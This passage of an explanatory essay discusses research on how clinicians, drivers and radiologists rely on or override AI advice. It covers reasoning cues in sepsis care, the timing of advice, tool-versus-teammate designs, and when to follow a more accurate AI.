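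Four of Linja's five experiments used software that reads handwritten digits. Each rule concerned a pair of digits, such as 4 and 9, and participants had to predict how the software would classify new examples. Linja compared several training methods and rotated them across the digit pairs so that no method would benefit from having easier digits. The fifth experiment used Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving. Linja gathered problems that drivers had described on social media, wrote rules about lanes and overly timid approaches, and tested whether people could predict what the car would do. Participants also rated their trust before the study, after the training and after the test.

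Predicting a machine's behaviour is close to the skill needed to override it well, but people in these experiments only had to predict. A nurse has to remember the rule while looking after several patients, and recognise that it applies to one of them. The digit experiments also cannot show whether such training helps domain experts more than others, because nearly everyone can read digits.

A test with nurses could teach half of them that alcohol withdrawal can raise a sepsis score by speeding up the pulse, and then give everyone a mixture of right and wrong alerts. It would need to include patients who have both conditions, because nurses who apply the rule too broadly might dismiss correct alerts about them. The training would then have replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. The rules also go out of date. A driver who learned in 2023 that the car drove too cautiously in some situation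 could be badly wrong about a later version.

The tutorial, the seven-level scale and a "playbook" based on the interviews are part of a toolkit called AIQ. Klein, one of its designers, works for a private company, MacroCognition, so tests by people with no stake in the tools would be especially useful.

### Reasoning cues in intensive care

A more radical proposal is to drop the recommendation. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue that most medical "decision support" does not support decisions, because it presents a conclusion that competes with the doctor's own. It may also ignore what matters most, such as whether a patient is improving. Suppose two patients have identical readings at noon, but one is nearly ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A system that uses only the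 noon readings will rate them the same. Sokol and colleagues want AI that helps doctors follow how a patient is changing and reason about what to do next.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied what doctors do with reasoning cues from an AI. A reasoning cue is a single piece of information that can influence someone's thinking, whether or not it recommends anything. The doctors were treating sepsis in intensive care, where they must decide how much fluid to give, whether to add vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and when to remove fluid with diuretics.

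For each patient, a model found 100 similar cases in hospital records, which were used to produce the cues. One display listed what was unusual about the patient. Others showed the estimated risk of death under a treatment the doctor selected, or how often other doctors had chosen it. For comparison, one display only recommended a treatment.

The researchers watched six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors to think aloud about four difficult cases taken from real records. Each doctor had a different AI display for each of three cases and none for the fourth. The doctors were fellows, who had finished residency and were just beginning to make decisions on their own, though the paper calls them experts.

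Mentioning a treatment could be enough to make doctors consider it. One patient, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Every AI display for this case mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 doctors who saw one, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them, while only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. With so few doctors, a difference this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Still, we would expect it from the RPD model, because people who check one option at a time depend on the right option occurring to them, as the lieutenant on the overpass found with the rope.

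Another cue made doctors look again at the evidence. The display for a woman in her sixties flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason to limit fluids, but according to her notes a recent scan had found no such disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag investigated the contradiction and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. The doctors who investigated disagreed with what the AI would have recommended, so the cue influenced them without their following it. In terms of data/frame theory, the cue led them to question a frame.

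Recommendations seldom changed a doctor's mind. All six doctors who saw the plain recommendation for the man in his seventies accepted it, but most doctors with other displays had reached a similar view. When advice conflicted with a doctor's first assessment, the doctor accepted it only after finding a new explanation that made sense of it. In one case, the display suggested a patient would do best with neither fluids nor vasopressors. This puzzled the doctor, who then realised a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure. The doctor gave some fluid anyway and planned to stop treatment if the patient improved.

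Cues can also steer people as strongly as recommendations. Many doctors hesitated between fluids and vasopressors for a woman in her eighties, but every doctor who saw the cue that most colleagues had avoided vasopressors in similar cases chose fluids. The doctors who treated her also avoided vasopressors, but they gave diuretics, which remove fluid. The study cannot establish who was right.

The predicted outcomes had a more serious weakness, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. Suppose that 100 patients look alike in the records, but half are mildly ill and half severely ill. With or without treatment, 10% of the mildly ill and 40% of the severely ill will die. If doctors treat ten of the mildly ill and 40 of the severely ill, 34% of the treated patients die and only 16% of the untreated ones. A display based on these records would make a harmless treatment look dangerous.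 For two of the four patients in the study, the AI favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors, and many doctors disagreed, perhaps rightly.

Sivaraman and colleagues found that cues change how doctors think, but their study does not show whether patients would benefit, because they chose cases without an agreed best treatment and did not score the decisions. Doctors' opinions of the displays cannot show this either, since users can misjudge whether a tool helps them. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

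The doctors saw little use for AI on decisions that guidelines already settle, except to confirm that they were following the guidelines. They wanted help with discretionary choices, such as how much fluid to give a patient with several failing organs. One member of an intensive care team called the unit "an evidence-free zone". Such choices are difficult to design for because they are the ones on which an AI has the least reliable evidence to learn from.

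### Whether the expert should answer first

Some of the doctors did not want the AI's information straight away. "I still want to look through first myself", one said. Another would think harder about an unusual heart rate only if the patient did not improve after a first assessment. An intensive care clinician hoped that AI might interrupt a mistaken line of thought, which would require the advice to arrive after the clinician had started reasoning.

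Experts who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice form a view independent of the machine's, but they may then ignore good advice. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that conventional recommendations often fail to influence experts partly because the experts have already recognised the situation and reached a judgement.

The German dermatologists and the quiz teams answered before seeing any advice, but the dermatologists rarely corrected their mistakes afterwards, while the quiz teams gained a great deal. The groups differed in too many ways for this comparison to show much about timing. It does suggest that asking for a first answer is not enough to produce good reliance on advice, and that people may need to be unsure of that answer before they will reconsider it.

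How much time this adds depends on the work. The intensive care teams typically reviewed five to ten patients in two hours, or 12 to 24 minutes per patient, so forming a view before opening the AI display would hardly delay them. A dispatcher handling a cardiac arrest does not have that much time. Expertise might matter too. If the RPD model is right, an experienced doctor forms a first view within seconds and loses little by stating it, while a trainee takes longer and may become attached to a worse one. Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether experts and novices receive advice before or after their first judgement, and recording both kinds of error and the time taken.

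A system could also wait for a sign that the expert's view may be wrong. In the invented case of the man in alcohol withdrawal, the nurse expected the pulse to slow within an hour of the painkiller. If the nurse had recorded that expectation, the system could have held its alert until the hour had passed and the pulse was still fast. The nurse would then have had the most reason to reconsider, but a patient who really had sepsis would have been treated an hour later.

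### Tool or teammate

A system that waits, watches and then interrupts behaves somewhat like a colleague. People have long disagreed about whether designers should want this. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in an NDM journal, returns to the question. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined a partnership in which the computer contributes as a colleague would, while Douglas Engelbart imagined instruments that extend what people can do and stay under their control.

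Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, is the best-known defender of Engelbart's side today and prefers the word "supertool". The newsletter *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* makes the same case and argues that the word "agent" causes misconceptions about computers, which have no goals or intentions of their own. The worry has some merit in emergency work. The paramedic who would follow a partner's change of attitude without knowing why had good reason to trust a trained colleague, but does not have the same reason to trust a risk score.

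The argument for designing AI as a teammate is that a tool does nothing until someone uses it, and a person who has fixated on one explanation will not think to use it. The clinician who wanted AI to interrupt mistaken thinking was asking for a system that acts without being prompted. Level 7 on the explanation scale also requires a system that adapts to its user, as a good colleague does.

These choices are separate, so a designer could let a system interrupt without letting it decide. The label "teammate" may itself matter if it leads people to accept more advice, but *What's in a Name?* (2026) warns that use of the term has grown faster than the evidence about it. The most useful experiment with experts would give them all the same advice, change only the label, and measure how much of the right and wrong advice they accept.

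### Testing people and AI together

Any of these designs could help in one kind of case and do harm in another. In *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies* (April 2026), Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues review 11 choices that researchers make when they test AI for safety-critical work, and argue that tests should be integrated, naturalistic, grounded and pattern-centred. The review assesses methods and does not show that tests designed this way predict accidents better than others.

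In their commentary on the nursing experiment, some of the same researchers recommend testing people and AI together over a range of cases. They warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can create new ones. They would rather help staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody foresaw. Hospitals cannot leave this to their senior staff, because in the studies that Morey and colleagues cite, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from the AI's mistakes.

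They also call joint testing the only reliable way at present to predict how an AI will affect people's performance at work. That seems too strong, because a hospital could display alerts at random on a few wards before buying a system for all of them, as the Copenhagen trial did on emergency calls. Such a trial includes the workload and false alarms of ordinary practice, but it may contain very few of the rare failures that joint tests include on purpose, so the two methods work best together. The study of reasoning cues is an early step by either standard. It used real cases, but the doctors considered them over a video call, with no patient to examine and no result to learn from.

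### Following the more accurate adviser

Helping experts reason about an AI's advice may be misplaced effort if they would do better to follow it. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) describes an experiment with radiologists that raises this concern. The AI outperformed about two-thirds of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overrode the AI when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain.

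An invented example shows how damaging this pattern can be. Suppose the AI is confident in 80 of 100 cases and right in 95% of those, but right in only 60% of the other 20. The radiologist is right 80% of the time in both groups.

| Whose answer counts | Right when the AI is confident (80 cases) | Right when the AI is uncertain (20 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the radiologist's | 64 | 16 | 80 |
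| Always the AI's | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| The AI's when it is confident, otherwise the radiologist's | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| The radiologist's when the AI is confident, otherwise the AI's | 64 | 12 | 76 |

Always following the AI is only a little worse than using it well, and much better than using it as the radiologists in the experiment tended to. A hospital that cannot teach its radiologists to use the AI well would therefore do better to have them always follow it. Displaying the AI's confidence may not be enough to teach them, since the Swedish dispatchers followed their tool about equally often whether its confidence was high or low.

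The argument for obeying the AI depends on knowing that it is more accurate. Biopsies or specialists can settle this for polyps and eardrums, but it is much harder to settle for sepsis. Sokol and colleagues point out that the definition of sepsis in children requires a suspected infection, which in practice means that a doctor has ordered a test for one. A system that predicts this label well may, like the Epic model, partly be detecting doctors' suspicions. They add that some developers give their systems laboratory results as of the time blood was drawn, hours before a ward would have them, so published accuracy can be higher than is achievable at the bedside. For treatment decisions, where doctors disagree about the best choice, there may be no accuracy figure that could justify obeying the AI.

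Even a system with proven accuracy can lack a decisive fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and someone has to be able to supply it, but an expert doesn't have to reconsider every answer. A radiology department could accept the AI's reading when its confidence score is high, and have radiologists read the remaining scans, plus a random sample of the high-confidence ones, without seeing the AI's answer. The department could use the sample to check whether the AI was still as accurate as when the department decided to follow it.
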